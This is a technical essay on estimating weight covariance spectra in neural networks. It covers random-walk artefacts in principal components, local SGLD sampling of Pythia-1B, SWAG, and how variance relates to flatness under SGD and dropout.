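When a chain is much shorter than the time localisation needs to take hold, it moves randomly in unused directions, as a random walk does. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, calculated that about 61% of the variance of such a walk lies along its first principal component, however many dimensions the walk has.

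The Gram matrix of the draws shows why. When a random walk has n steps in a space with far more than n dimensions, the steps are nearly perpendicular to one another. The positions after i steps and after j steps share their first min(i, j) steps, so their inner product is approximately min(i, j) times the squared length of one step. The Gram matrix therefore depends only on when the sampler recorded each position, not on the loss or on which weights were sampled.

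The inverse of the matrix with entries min(i, j) has 2 on the diagonal and −1 on either side of it, except in the last corner. Applying this inverse to a cosine wave gives

2cos(θt) − cos(θ(t − 1)) − cos(θ(t + 1)) = 2(1 − cos θ) cos(θt),

so cosines are eigenvectors, apart from effects at the two ends. Subtracting the mean position leaves the cosines that complete a whole number of half-periods during the run, which have θ = πk/n for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The eigenvalues of the centred Gram matrix are then proportional to

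1/[2(1 − cos(πk/n))] ≈ n²/(π²k²).

The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, so the kth component's share of the variance is 6/(π²k²). The first component accounts for 61%, the second for 15% and the third for 7%, and the first twelve together cover 95%. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein reach this result by showing that, for long walks, the matrices approach circulant ones, whose eigenvectors are always waves. They divide the eigenvalues by the trace of the uncentred matrix, n²/2, and then rescale the shares to add up to 1. Dividing by the centred trace, n²/6, gives the right shares directly.

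A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched the formula closely, as did a walk in 1,000 dimensions whose steps were larger in some directions than in others. The movement along each component was a cosine, and plotting one component against another produced a smooth curve that does not look random.

The effect can be very large for a covariance matrix of weights. A long random walk has a participation ratio of 2.5, even if it moves freely in a million directions. The top eigenvalue of its covariance matrix is about dηn/π², where d is the number of unused directions, η is the step size and n is the number of steps. With d = 1,000,000, η = 1/46,000 and n = 1,000, the top eigenvalue is about 2,200, whereas the true variance with γ = 1 is 1 in every direction.

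Pooling chains changes the pattern of eigenvalues but doesn't remove the error. If C chains all start at the trained weights and move away independently, the first C − 1 eigenvalues of the pooled covariance are equal. With ten chains, the first nine eigenvalues account for 78% of the variance. A researcher who asked for the top three eigenvalues, the default in Timaeus' accumulator, would see three nearly equal numbers and could mistake them for a plateau of unused directions at 1/γ.

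Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also considered a random walk in a quadratic basin. A chain that starts at the minimum behaves like a free random walk until the pull towards the minimum balances the noise. In high dimensions, it then stays at a nearly constant distance from the minimum. If the basin has many different curvatures, directions of low curvature come to dominate the principal components. The leading eigenvectors of an unsettled chain can therefore lie along directions of low curvature, but their order and the steep fall of their eigenvalues still come from the random walk.

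Economists see the same problem in time series. Onatski and Wang (2021), in *Spurious Factor Analysis*, show that a few principal components absorb nearly all the variation in large sets of drifting variables that have no common factors. Standard criteria for choosing the number of factors then wrongly indicate that common factors exist. In *Spurious Factors in Data with Local-to-Unit Roots* (2024), they find a similar effect in variables that return slowly to their mean, as a weakly localised chain does. The effect can also appear when only some of the variables drift. In a simulation of 100 such variables, all unrelated, *Principal Component Analysis for a Mix of Stationary and Nonstationary Variables* (2026) reports that three components seemed to explain 38% of the variance in 100 observations.

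Real training paths can also resemble random walks. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million weights, for 150,000 steps. They recorded its weights at every step for 1,500 steps at the beginning, middle and end of training, and randomly projected them to 30,000 dimensions. The variances mostly followed the random-walk pattern, but the first component's share was even larger, particularly at the end. This suggests steady drift in one direction on top of the random movement. A linear classifier trained on CIFAR-10 looked more like a settled chain in a quadratic basin by the middle of its training. These were ordinary training runs, without the noise that SGLD adds, so they don't measure how often posterior samplers fail, but they show that a low-dimensional path is weak evidence of low-dimensional structure in the loss.

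Researchers who simulate proteins have a test for this error, called the cosine content. GROMACS's *Covariance analysis*, from the manual of a widely used molecular simulation program, recommends comparing the movement along each leading component with the cosine that random diffusion would produce. Let q be the kth unit eigenvector of the Gram matrix for a single chain of K draws. Its entries qₜ are proportional to the positions along the kth component, and the cosine content is

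(2/K) [ sum over t of qₜ cos(πkt/K) ]².

A cosine content close to 1 for the first few components suggests that diffusion caused the largest movements. The Max Planck Institute for Biophysical Chemistry cautions that the direction may still be meaningful, because a high value shows only that the movement has not converged. Cosine content alone also can't identify the cause. A chain that jumps once between two regions, halfway through the run, has a cosine content of 0.81 along the line between them, so plotting the positions is also worthwhile.

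### A chain that has left the neighbourhood

A local posterior is useful only if its draws still describe the trained network. To test this in Pythia-1B, Ji and colleagues defined a region of weight space where the model's bracket predictions stay almost the same. Within this region, the loss changes by at most 0.1, accuracy changes by at most two percentage points, and the KL divergence from the original predictions is at most 0.02. No weight matrix moves by more than half its typical weight size.

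They sampled four attention heads, one MLP and the full model, each at four points in training, and ran two chains of 160 steps for each of the 24 conditions. They first used the settings from their own survey of the model, with nβ = 1.77 and γ between 0.012 and 0.1. In chains with these settings, the loss gradient's contribution to a typical step was about 100,000 times smaller than the noise. They then repeated the test with settings from the *DevInterp* library, which have γ = 100 and a much higher nβ. The table gives medians over the conditions, except for the last column, which gives the full model's average loss during sampling at the end of training. Its loss before sampling was 1.38.

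| Settings | Displacement, in typical weight sizes | Chains ending inside the region | KL from original predictions | Full-model loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Library, η = 0.00001, nβ = 636 | 2.96 | 0 of 48 | 1.56 | 0.81 |
| Library, η = 0.0001, nβ = 636 | 6.88 | 0 of 48 | 3.20 | 3.42 |
| Library, η = 0.00001, nβ = 1,700 | 2.96 | 0 of 48 | 2.24 | 1.12 |
| Library, η = 0.0001, nβ = 1,700 | 6.88 | 0 of 48 | 3.53 | 7.24 |
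| Ji and colleagues' survey | 4.76 | 0 of 48 | 3.28 | 10.56 |
| η = 0.0000001, γ = 1 million | 0.08 | 48 of 48 | 0.00016 | 1.41 |

The displacement limit alone would exclude these chains from the region, but their predictions had also changed drastically. The smallest median KL among chains outside the region was 78 times the KL limit.

The noise explains the measured distances almost perfectly. With the loss removed, a localised random walk has a variance of (1 − exp(−ηγt))/γ per weight after t steps. For 160 steps at γ = 100, the standard deviations are 0.038 and 0.089 for the two step sizes, a ratio of 2.32. The measured displacements, 2.96 and 6.88, have the same ratio. Nearly tripling nβ didn't change the displacements.

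The gradient did affect the loss. At the smaller step size, the average loss fell below its starting value in most conditions, which made the LLC estimates negative. Pythia-1B was trained on general text, so its weights were not at a minimum of the bracket loss, and the chains were in effect training it further on brackets. In a control run with the survey's settings, the full model's average loss was 11.59 without the gradient and 10.56 with it, both far above 1.38.

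Stronger localisation keeps the chain closer to its centre but reduces the influence of the data. Ji and colleagues calculate that keeping a chain within about 0.05 typical weight sizes takes a γ of about 700,000, at which the chain samples little but the Gaussian pull. In units of the typical weight size, a spread of 0.05 corresponds to γ = 400, so nβ/γ is 1.6 when nβ = 636. At that ratio, their Fisher matrix measurements imply that each of the four attention heads would have between 0.1 and 0.2 effective parameters at the end of training, out of 2.1 million weights per head. Raising nβ would restore the influence of the data, but the chain would need smaller steps and a longer run.

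A better sampler doesn't fully avoid this trade-off. Ji and colleagues also ran a Metropolis-corrected sampler with full-batch gradients on seven components at six points in training, sampling with both the actual loss and its quadratic approximation. In 405 of 630 pairs of runs, both sets of chains passed standard convergence tests for the loss. With fairly strong localisation, the chains passed at lower values of nβ, where the Gaussian pull still mostly determined the posterior. They tended to fail at high nβ, where the data should shape the posterior most, because the stiffest directions forced small steps.

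Ji and colleagues did not compute Σ, so this account of its form in their runs is an inference. At the library's settings, the leading eigenvectors would mostly describe the random walk, and their eigenvalues would be large for the reasons given above. With strong localisation and enough draws, Σ would be close to the identity matrix divided by γ. In either case, Σ would not show which weights could vary freely.

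The inference is less certain for stiff directions. At the library's settings, the gradient's contribution was at most about 0.4% as long as the noise, but both lengths are measured across all the weights. The noise is spread over all of them, while the gradient may lie mainly along a few directions. If the gradient lay along a single direction in a head with 2.1 million weights, it could be up to about six times the typical noise in that direction. The loss could therefore limit the variance along a few stiff directions even in these runs, but 160 draws of 2.1 million weights are far too few for a small variance to show up in the spectrum.

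There is also good evidence that local sampling can work in large networks. Hitchcock and Hoogland recovered the known LLCs of deep linear networks with up to 100 million weights, which would be hard to explain if the loss had not affected their samples. This is weaker evidence about Σ than about the LLC. It is compatible with the Pythia-1B result, because the chains in the linear networks started at exact minima and ran for about 300 times as many steps. The theorem behind the estimator also requires a bounded neighbourhood in which no point has a lower loss than the starting point. Hitchcock and Hoogland acknowledge that a Gaussian pull doesn't enforce such a boundary, and the Pythia-1B chains that found lower losses violated the condition.

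### Checking a sampled covariance matrix

A researcher can first check whether the draws still represent the trained network by recording how far each weight matrix has moved, relative to its typical weight size, and how much the network's predictions have changed. If the final draws make very different predictions, even an accurate Σ would describe the wrong region. Checking the average loss is not enough, because it fell in some of the Pythia-1B chains while the predictions moved far from the original ones.

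The next check is a control run that omits the loss gradient but keeps the same step size, localisation, number of chains and spacing of draws. It takes little compute because the sampler never has to run the network. If the control has nearly the same leading eigenvalues as the real run, the loss did not produce them. Ji and colleagues used the same random numbers in both runs, which isolates the gradient's effect on each step. Sharing random numbers also makes the eigenvectors directly comparable, and close agreement between the runs means that the eigenvectors came from the noise.

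To test whether the eigenvectors are reproducible, however, the runs must use different random numbers. Otherwise, two pure random walks will agree perfectly. Suppose v₁, …, vₘ are the leading eigenvectors from one run and w₁, …, wₘ those from another. GROMACS's manual defines their subspace overlap as

(1/m) × sum over i and j of (vᵢ · wⱼ)².

The overlap is 1 if the two sets of directions span the same space, and about m/d if they are unrelated. For m = 10 directions among d = 1,000,000 weights, m/d is 0.00001, so an overlap of 0.1 would be far above chance. The same formula can compare the first and second halves of one chain. In high dimensions, the two halves of a random walk have almost no overlap, because each half moves in new directions.

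A low overlap is harder to interpret. The formula ignores the eigenvalues, and the manual notes that it gives too low a value when several of them are equal. Even settled chains would have a low overlap if their leading eigenvectors were arbitrary selections from a plateau of unused directions. Increasing m helps only if the number of draws allows it to cover the whole plateau. The manual's alternative compares the square roots of the two covariance matrices, A and B:

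1 − √[ tr((A^½ − B^½)²) / (tr A + tr B) ].

This measure takes the eigenvalues into account and needs no choice of m. It equals 1 when the matrices are identical and 0 when the two runs vary in completely separate directions.

Doubling the chain's length, the test suggested earlier for slow directions, also helps to distinguish a random walk from a plateau. The top eigenvalue of a single random walk doubles too, and the cosine content stays near 1. In a settled chain, extra draws bring an inflated top eigenvalue down towards the true variance. Comparing chains by their positions along a few fixed directions, as well as by their losses, also helps because unused directions don't affect the loss.

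The last check is to measure the loss along each eigenvector. For an eigenvector with variance s in a quadratic basin, moving the trained weights a distance of √s should raise nβL by

nβhs/2 = (1 − γs)/2.

The rise in loss is 0 for an unused direction and close to 1/2 for one that the data firmly determine. A much larger rise means that the eigenvalue is inflated or the basin is not quadratic. A small rise is less informative than it seems, because most directions in a large network are fairly loose. For example, if 1,000 out of a million directions have a curvature of 1 and the rest are flat, a random direction has a curvature of about 0.001. It is therefore useful to compare the rise with that from steps of the same length in random directions. If the loss rises just as much for those steps, the direction the sampler found is no looser than a random one.

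It is best to measure the change in loss in both directions along the eigenvector and average the two, which removes the effect of any slope. If the loss falls on one side and rises on the other, the trained weights are not at a minimum, and the chain may have been moving steadily downhill. Such a drift can dominate the first principal component, and it would recur in every chain, whatever the random numbers. The eigenvector could therefore pass the overlap test even though it is a direction of descent, not one in which the loss only weakly constrains the weights.

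## Spectra measured in trained networks

In one of the most direct measurements of a posterior weight spectrum, Heber and colleagues sampled a handwritten-digit classifier with their TATi software. Their three spectra agree closely, but the sampler's settings suggest that the chains were moving almost freely. Most other measured spectra come from weights recorded during ordinary training. These spectra relate to the loss differently from those of posterior samples, and in some networks the relation is reversed.

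### A sampled digit classifier

The classifier connects the 784 pixels of an MNIST image directly to ten outputs, one for each digit, so it has 7,840 weights and ten biases. Heber and colleagues trained it on 55,000 images and then ran three chains from the same weights with different random seeds. Each chain took a million BAOAB steps with batches of 550 images, a step size of 0.125, a friction of 10 and an inverse temperature of 10.

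The three spectra agreed to within about 1%, which Heber and colleagues took as a sign that the chains no longer depended on their starting point and had sampled the distribution representatively. A few eigenvalues were very large, with the first at 2.1 million, and many others were at least three or four orders of magnitude smaller.

They then plotted the loss in the plane of the first and 64th eigenvectors, centred on a trained network with 92.6% accuracy. The plots covered distances from 10 down to 0.00001. At the largest scale, the loss formed a smooth funnel that was clearly wider in one direction than the other. Using the 100th eigenvector instead of the 64th gave essentially the same picture.

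At the smallest scales, the bottom of the funnel looked dented, and Heber and colleagues concluded that it contains many local minima. This can't be right for a classifier without hidden layers, because its loss (the cross-entropy of a softmax applied to a linear function) is convex in the weights. No plane through weight space can therefore contain separate minima of different depths. The minima in the plots differ in loss by less than 0.00001, and rounding errors are a likely cause.

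They repeated the procedure with a hidden layer of 100 sigmoid units, which raises the number of weights to 79,510. The loss in the plane of the first and 100th eigenvectors was again a smooth funnel at a scale of 10, with dents at scales of 0.1 and below. This network's loss is not convex, so some of those dents could be real.

### Directions that nothing holds in place

These runs appear to have had neither a prior nor a localisation term to limit how far the weights move in directions that don't affect the loss. The TATi paper shows in an appendix that, for this classifier, exp(−βL) does not fall to zero as certain weights grow, and suggests adding an L2 penalty, proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Without such a term, the distribution has no finite covariance, and a longer run gives larger eigenvalues.

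Many of the unlimited directions can be counted. The softmax function depends only on the differences between the ten outputs, so adding the same number to all ten weights from a pixel changes no prediction. This gives one direction for each pixel and one for the biases, making 785 directions, a tenth of the total. If a pixel is black in every training image, its ten weights can vary independently without changing any training prediction, which adds nine more directions. With b such pixels, the count is 785 + 9b. MNIST digits sit in the middle of the frame, so some pixels are always black. If b were 50, the count would be 1,235.

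Pixels that are lit in only one training image cause a related problem. Raising the weight from such a pixel to the correct digit always lowers that image's loss, which approaches zero but never reaches it. The weight can therefore grow without limit in one direction.

Heber and colleagues noticed one free direction, the common shift of the biases, and suggested that it might explain why the first eigenvalue was so large. In a later experiment with a classifier distinguishing only 7s from 9s, they held the biases fixed, which removed that direction but left at least 784 other free directions, half of the 1,568 remaining dimensions.

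### The spectrum of a random walk

The bias shift is too small to explain an eigenvalue of 2.1 million. With no force acting on it, each weight has a velocity with variance 1/10, and friction leaves a fraction e^(−1.25) = 0.29 of the velocity after each step. Over a long run, the variance of a weight's position therefore grows per step by

0.125² × 0.1 × (1 + 0.29)/(1 − 0.29) ≈ 0.0028.

After a million steps, the variance is about 2,800. The variance around the chain's own mean averages a sixth of that, about 470, which is thousands of times too small.

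The first principal component of a random walk has a much larger eigenvalue because it combines movement in all the free directions. If all 7,850 directions were free, the random-walk formula from the previous section would give an eigenvalue of about 2.2 million, and the measured value is 94% of that.

The other reported features also fit a random walk. A walk's eigenvalues fall as the inverse square of their rank, so those after the 32nd are at least three orders of magnitude smaller than the first, and the 100th is four orders smaller. They also hardly depend on the random seed. In 7,850 dimensions they should vary by about √(2/7,850), or 1.6%, between runs, so agreement to within about 1% is not evidence that the chains had converged. Heber and colleagues also remark that small perturbations can make eigenvectors in such high dimensions perpendicular, although the eigenvalues are stable.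 Independent random walks also have stable eigenvalues and unrelated eigenvectors.

The likely cause is a very high temperature. The inverse temperature of 10 appears to multiply the average loss, and in the untempered posterior for 55,000 images that multiplier, nβ, would be 55,000. Heber and colleagues note that the loss rose during sampling and that the chains moved far from where they started. The largest eigenvalue is 2.1 million, and its square root gives a standard deviation of about 1,450 along the first eigenvector. The widest loss plot covers less than 1% of that distance on either side.

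This diagnosis relies on the published settings and a few summary numbers. The draws themselves could confirm it, for instance if their cosine content was close to 1. The loss plots show that the loss is anisotropic whether or not the chains had settled, but a comparison of two eigenvectors is little evidence about the other 7,848. Repeating the sampling with a localisation strength of 1 and a much lower temperature would provide a check, because at least 785 eigenvalues should then equal 1.

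### Weights recorded during ordinary training

Stochastic gradient descent keeps moving near a minimum because each batch gives a slightly different gradient. Recording the weights during this movement takes almost no extra computation, so researchers have often used their covariance in place of the covariance across posterior samples. Whether this is a good approximation depends on the noise in the gradient.

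Let α be the learning rate, m the batch size and C the covariance of the gradient from one training example to another. Near a minimum, one step of SGD is

u′ = u − α(Hu + ξ),

where ξ is the error of the batch gradient and has covariance C/m. If the errors of different steps are independent, the covariance after the step is

(I − αH)Σ(I − αH) + α²C/m.

In the stationary state this equals Σ. Cancelling Σ and dividing by α leaves

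HΣ + ΣH = (α/m)C + αHΣH.

The last term is negligible when the learning rate is small, which gives

HΣ + ΣH = (α/m)C.

Gross, Raulf and Räth (2024), in *Weight fluctuations in (deep) linear neural networks*, use this equation to analyse SGD's fluctuations. If H and C have the same eigenvectors, the variance in a direction with curvature h and gradient noise c is

s = αc/(2mh).

A posterior sampler adds the same amount of noise in every direction, so the variance in each direction depends only on the curvature. In SGD the noise c also varies with direction, and the table shows how much this changes the variance. The table uses α = 0.01 and m = 5 for SGD, and nβ = 100 and γ = 1 for the local posterior.

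| Curvature h | Local posterior | SGD, c = 10 everywhere | SGD, c = h | SGD, c = h² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0010 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.0099 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 0.091 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| 0 | 1 | Grows without limit | 0 | 0 |

SGD resembles the posterior only if its gradient noise is equal in all directions. If the noise is proportional to the curvature, the weight covariance Σ has the same variance in every curved direction, so it doesn't show how flat each one is. If the noise grows faster than the curvature, the directions with the highest curvature have the largest variance. In the last two cases, SGD never moves along a flat direction, because the gradient along it is zero for every batch.

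C is often assumed to be proportional to H, and in linear regression this becomes exact as the number of examples grows. Gross and colleagues show that C approaches σ²H, where σ² is the variance of the random errors in the labels, and that every weight then has variance ασ²/(2m). In their simulations, the fluctuations became essentially isotropic once there were about 100 times as many examples as weights. With fewer examples than weights, a linear model can fit every example exactly. Each example's gradient is then zero at the minimum, so SGD stops moving and the covariance is zero, even in directions where the loss is flat.

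### SWAG

*A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Maddox, Garipov and colleagues, 2019) introduced SWA-Gaussian (SWAG), which approximates the posterior of a large network with a Gaussian. It builds on stochastic weight averaging (SWA), which continues training at a high constant learning rate and averages the weights recorded at the end of each epoch (a full pass through the training data). SWAG uses this average as the Gaussian's mean and estimates the covariance from the same recorded weights.

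The covariance has two parts. The first is a diagonal matrix with the variance of each weight, which requires only running averages of the weights and their squares. The second comes from the last K recordings. SWAG subtracts the running mean from each one and stores the results as the columns of a matrix D. The full covariance is

½ [diagonal variances + DDᵀ/(K − 1)].

The factor of ½ is needed because each part already contains the variances of the individual weights. The method stores K + 2 vectors of length d. It draws new weights by multiplying the diagonal standard deviations by one set of random numbers and the columns of D by another, which takes about Kd operations.

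This construction changes the spectrum. If D reproduces the covariance of the recordings exactly, adding the diagonal part keeps the weights' variances but halves their covariances. For the two-weight valley, the covariance of −0.48 becomes −0.24, and the eigenvalues change from 1 and 0.04 to 0.76 and 0.28. SWAG would represent the valley as less than twice as long as it is wide, when it is five times as long. Calculating the spectrum of the recordings from D alone avoids this change.

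The SWAG paper also checks whether the Gaussian matches the loss. It plots the posterior density of a 164-layer image classifier, trained on CIFAR-100, along several eigenvectors of the SWAG covariance and in the planes spanned by the first and second eigenvectors and by the third and fourth. The Gaussian fitted the density closely in these planes. This is a success for such a large network, because an earlier theory by Mandt, Hoffman and Blei justified using SGD as a sampler only under assumptions that Maddox and colleagues show deep networks don't satisfy.

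The plots are weaker evidence about the rest of the spectrum. They cover a handful of directions, all chosen because SGD moved along them. The Gaussian's overall width also depends on the learning rate, since s is proportional to α, so a good fit in width could partly reflect a well-chosen learning rate. However, one overall scale can't make several directions fit at once unless their relative widths are also right.

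### Larger variance in sharper directions

Feng and Tu found in *How neural networks find generalizable solutions* (2020) that the weights varied most during SGD along the sharpest directions of the loss. Their main network classified MNIST digits with two hidden layers of 50 ReLU units each, and they studied the 2,500 weights between those layers. Once the loss was falling only slowly, they recorded these weights at every step for ten epochs, or 12,000 steps, and computed the principal components of the recorded values.

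The weights drifted steadily along the first component, which had by far the largest variance. This drift widened the gap between the output for the correct digit and the outputs for the others. The loss kept falling along the way, so the large variance came from continued training, not from movement around a minimum in a loose direction. The other components looked like random motion. The first 35 or so of them held more than 90% of their total variance, and between the 20th and the 200th the variance fell roughly as the rank to the power −2.6.

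Feng and Tu then measured the flatness F of each component, which they defined as the width of the interval in which the loss stays below e ≈ 2.72 times its value at the trained weights. For a quadratic loss, the curvature is proportional to 1/F², so the variance across posterior samples would be proportional to F². They found instead that the variance was approximately proportional to 1/F⁴, so a direction twice as flat had about a sixteenth of the variance rather than four times as much.

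The relation held for several batch sizes and learning rates, for SGD with momentum and the Adam optimiser, and for convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The leading eigenvectors of these covariance matrices are therefore stiff directions rather than loose ones.

A second experiment also suggests that the leading components matter to the network's function. Feng and Tu trained a network to distinguish 0s from 1s and then trained it to distinguish 2s from 3s, which made it forget the first task. When they penalised movement along the first 200 principal components from the first task, with a stronger penalty in directions where the loss was sharper, the network learned the second task and kept its performance on the first. An existing method that penalises changes to individual weights worked best when it constrained all 2,500 of them, but even then it balanced the two tasks less well.

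### Explanations for the inverse relation

Feng and Tu explain the inverse relation through differences between batches. The loss on each batch has its own minimum, slightly displaced from the overall one, and pulls the weights towards it. In a flat direction this pull is weak, so the random kicks to the weights are smaller. From their measurements of the batch losses, they infer that the strength of the kicks, and so the variance, should be proportional to 1/F². They attribute the difference from the observed 1/F⁴ to simplifications in the theory.

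The argument also requires that the weights have not settled. The overall loss was so small that its restoring force needed a long time to act, and Feng and Tu ignore that force in calculating the variance. In a direction where only the kicks matter, the variance after k steps is α²ck/m, and the variance around the run's own mean is about a sixth of this. It depends on the noise c but not on the curvature. If c is proportional to h, the settled variance αc/(2mh) is the same in every direction, but the unsettled variance is proportional to h, which is an inverse relation. The two expressions are equal when

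h = 3/(αk).

With Feng and Tu's learning rate of 0.1 and 12,000 steps, this curvature is 0.0025. If the noise were independent from step to step, directions much flatter than this would follow the inverse relation simply because the run was too short.

*Correlated Noise in Epoch-Based Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Kühn and Rosenow, 2023) shows that the noise is not independent from batch to batch, and that the relation can persist in a run of any length. Training usually shuffles the examples and uses each once per epoch. If the weights hardly change during an epoch, the errors in its batch gradients must add up to zero, because the batch gradients average to the full gradient. A batch that pushes the weights too far one way therefore makes later batches in the epoch more likely to push them back.

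If an epoch has M batches, two errors from the same epoch have a correlation of −1/(M − 1). Two steps that are j apart fall in the same epoch with probability (M − j)/M, so the overall correlation between their errors is

−(M − j)/[M(M − 1)].

Each correlation is tiny, about −0.001 for M = 1,000, but there are many of them. In a stiff direction the restoring force erases each kick within a small part of an epoch, before the later ones can cancel it, so the usual formula holds. In a loose direction the kicks last for more than an epoch and largely cancel. The changeover comes at a curvature of 3(1 − μ)/(αM), where μ is the momentum parameter, which sets how much of each step carries over into the next. Without momentum this is the same expression as for a short run, with the length of an epoch in place of the length of the run. Below the changeover the variance is

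α²cM/[6m(1 − μ)²],

so it is proportional to the gradient noise. If that noise is proportional to the curvature, so is the variance.

Kühn and Rosenow tested this on LeNet, a convolutional network with about 137,000 weights, trained on CIFAR-10. They recorded 20 epochs of 1,000 steps each and subtracted the average drift. They measured variance along the 5,000 Hessian eigenvectors with the largest curvatures instead of along principal components. With α = 0.0007 and μ = 0.9, the predicted changeover is at a curvature of 0.43. The variance was roughly constant above this value and grew as the 1.08th power of the curvature below it, close to the predicted power of 1. A more modern ResNet gave similar results. When they drew each batch from all the examples regardless of earlier batches, the negative correlations disappeared and the variances changed considerably. This is strong evidence that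 using each example once per epoch suppresses movement in low-curvature directions.

The same effect should matter for SWAG, which records the weights once per epoch. The gradient noise in a flat direction has just cancelled out at the end of an epoch, so these samples probably capture even less movement in that direction than samples taken at every step.

### Principal components exaggerate the relation

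Kühn and Rosenow also argue that part of Feng and Tu's result comes from measuring along principal components. They simulated 12,000 steps of SGD in 2,500 dimensions, the size of Feng and Tu's experiment, with the same curvature and the same noise in every direction. Variances and correlation times still differed widely from one principal component to another, although each was the same along all the original axes.

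This artefact can't create an inverse relation by itself, because all the curvatures in the simulation were the same, but it can make a real relation look steeper. For the 450 weights of LeNet's first layer, the variance grew as curvature to the power 1.02 along Hessian eigenvectors and 1.54 along principal components. In terms of flatness F, these are about 1/F² and 1/F³, while Feng and Tu's 1/F⁴ corresponds to curvature squared. The evidence therefore favours an inverse relation close to 1/F², which Feng and Tu's theory predicts.

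Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent and Anomaly of Variance-flatness Relation in Artificial Neural Networks*, call the inverse relation between variance and flatness an anomaly because it seems to violate the Boltzmann distribution. They resolve it by replacing the loss with another energy function, whose matrix of second derivatives is proportional to Σ⁻¹. Directions of large variance are then flat in the new energy. This is correct but almost true by definition, since every Gaussian distribution has such an energy. A researcher can't use the new energy to identify which directions are flat in the loss.

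They measured Σ and the gradient noise in a network with two hidden layers, then inferred the curvature from the stationary equation, which makes it proportional to the noise divided by the variance along each principal component. At a learning rate of 0.1, the variance scaled as r^−2.5 and the noise as r^−1.3, where r is the component's rank, so the inferred curvature scaled as r^1.2. The directions of largest variance therefore appeared to be the flattest, as in a posterior sample but contrary to what Feng and Tu found.

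Xiong and colleagues suggest that the two results differ because Feng and Tu measured flatness far from the minimum. The stationary equation is a more likely source of error. It holds only if the weights have settled and successive kicks are independent. If either condition fails in a loose direction, the variance is smaller than the equation predicts, and the inferred curvature is too high. Using principal components adds to this error because it makes the variances at the end of the ranking too small. Kühn and Rosenow computed the curvatures directly from the Hessian, so their measurements are better evidence.

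### Linear networks with one and two layers

Gross and colleagues looked for the simplest network in which variance and flatness are inversely related. They found no such relation in a one-layer linear network. When there are only slightly more examples than weights, the label errors mix the Hessian's eigenvectors in the gradient noise, so the noise covariance C is no longer proportional to the Hessian H. The weights then vary more in some directions than in others. But the loss is about equally steep along all these directions, so variance and flatness are unrelated.

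In a two-layer linear network, variance and flatness are inversely related, which Gross and colleagues attribute to the coupling between the layers. The coupling leaves some directions in each layer with neither gradient noise nor a restoring force. In a network with a single output, for example, the second layer takes one weighted sum of the hidden units, so a change to the first layer that preserves this sum doesn't affect the output. The loss is flat in that direction, and no batch produces a gradient along it. Directions that change the sum have both curvature and gradient noise.

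This explanation doesn't require a short run or a schedule that uses each example once per epoch. The theory treats the noise in successive steps as independent, and the simulations mainly drew examples with replacement. It therefore differs from the explanation Kühn and Rosenow found, and both could apply in the same network. Gross and colleagues derive it for random Gaussian inputs and noisy labels, with more examples than weights, so its contribution in a large network is uncertain.

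### Dropout, transformers and later uses

The inverse relation also appears without mini-batches. In *Dropout in training neural networks*, Zhang, Zhou and Xu (2021) trained networks on all the examples at every step, so the only randomness came from dropout, which switches off random units each time. They took 3,000 samples of the weights or of their gradients and compared the variance along each principal component with the width of the loss along that component. Sharper directions had larger variances in fully connected networks on MNIST, a ResNet on CIFAR-100 and a transformer on Multi30k, a set of image captions used to train translation models.

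Dropout selects units independently at each step, so its noise doesn't cancel over an epoch. The relation in these networks must have another cause, such as noise that is stronger in sharp directions combined with a run too short for the weights to settle. Some of the measurements directly support the idea that the noise is stronger in sharp directions, because they measure the covariance of gradients at fixed weights, which is the noise itself. They therefore don't measure how far the weights move. Zhang and colleagues introduced them partly because the weights of larger networks can change a great deal during a long recording, which adds variation unrelated to the noise.

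These studies of SGD and dropout date from 2019 to 2024 and mostly used networks that were small for their time. SWAG is still used, including on transformers. In *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025) applied it to image classifiers, a network that predicts properties of molecules, and a small BERT transformer trained from scratch to classify the sentiment of sentences. For most of these networks, they recorded the weights 100 times and kept all 100 deviations. They chose the learning rate, and with it the width of the Gaussian, by how well the predictions fitted held-out data.

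Jordahn and colleagues measured predictions rather than spectra, but their comparison of SWA with SWAG isolates the effect of the covariance on predictions, because both methods use the same average weights and only SWAG adds variation around them. They ranked these two methods, ordinary training and two other approximations by the probability each assigned to the correct answers on test data, with 1 as the best rank. The table shows average ranks across the datasets, for single networks and for ensembles that average the predictions of separately trained networks.

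| Method | Single network | Ensemble of 5 | Ensemble of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 4.6 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| SWA (average weights only) | 3.5 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| SWAG (average weights and covariance) | 1.4 | 2.4 | 3.1 |

For a single network, adding the covariance improved the predictions considerably, so the variation that SWAG records is not just noise. In ensembles of 20 networks, adding it made the predictions slightly worse. Jordahn and colleagues ruled out having drawn too few samples from the Gaussians as the reason, because the predictions stopped improving at about 200 samples. The improvement for single networks doesn't show that the eigenvalues are correct, because the learning rate was tuned to give good predictions and a covariance with the wrong shape can still correct overconfidence.

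## From the covariance of weights to the covariance of losses

In a network with a million weights, each eigenvector of Σ is a list of a million numbers with no evident meaning. Adam and colleagues point out that even the size of one entry is partly arbitrary, because ReLU units can be rescaled without changing the network's output. The leading eigenvectors are also the directions that least affect the network's performance on its training data. A researcher can connect Σ to behaviour by measuring how the losses on individual inputs vary across the draws.

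### The first-order formula

Let ℓᵢ(w) be the loss on input i, and let gᵢ be its gradient at the trained weights. For a small displacement u,

ℓᵢ(w* + u) ≈ ℓᵢ(w*) + gᵢᵀu.

The constant ℓᵢ(w*) doesn't affect the covariance, so

Cov(ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ) ≈ Cov(gᵢᵀu, gⱼᵀu) = gᵢᵀΣgⱼ.

If Σ has eigenvectors vₖ with eigenvalues sₖ, then gᵢᵀΣgⱼ equals the sum over k of sₖ(gᵢᵀvₖ)(gⱼᵀvₖ). Each direction contributes its variance times the slopes of the two losses along it. Even a direction with large variance contributes nothing if either loss has zero slope along it.

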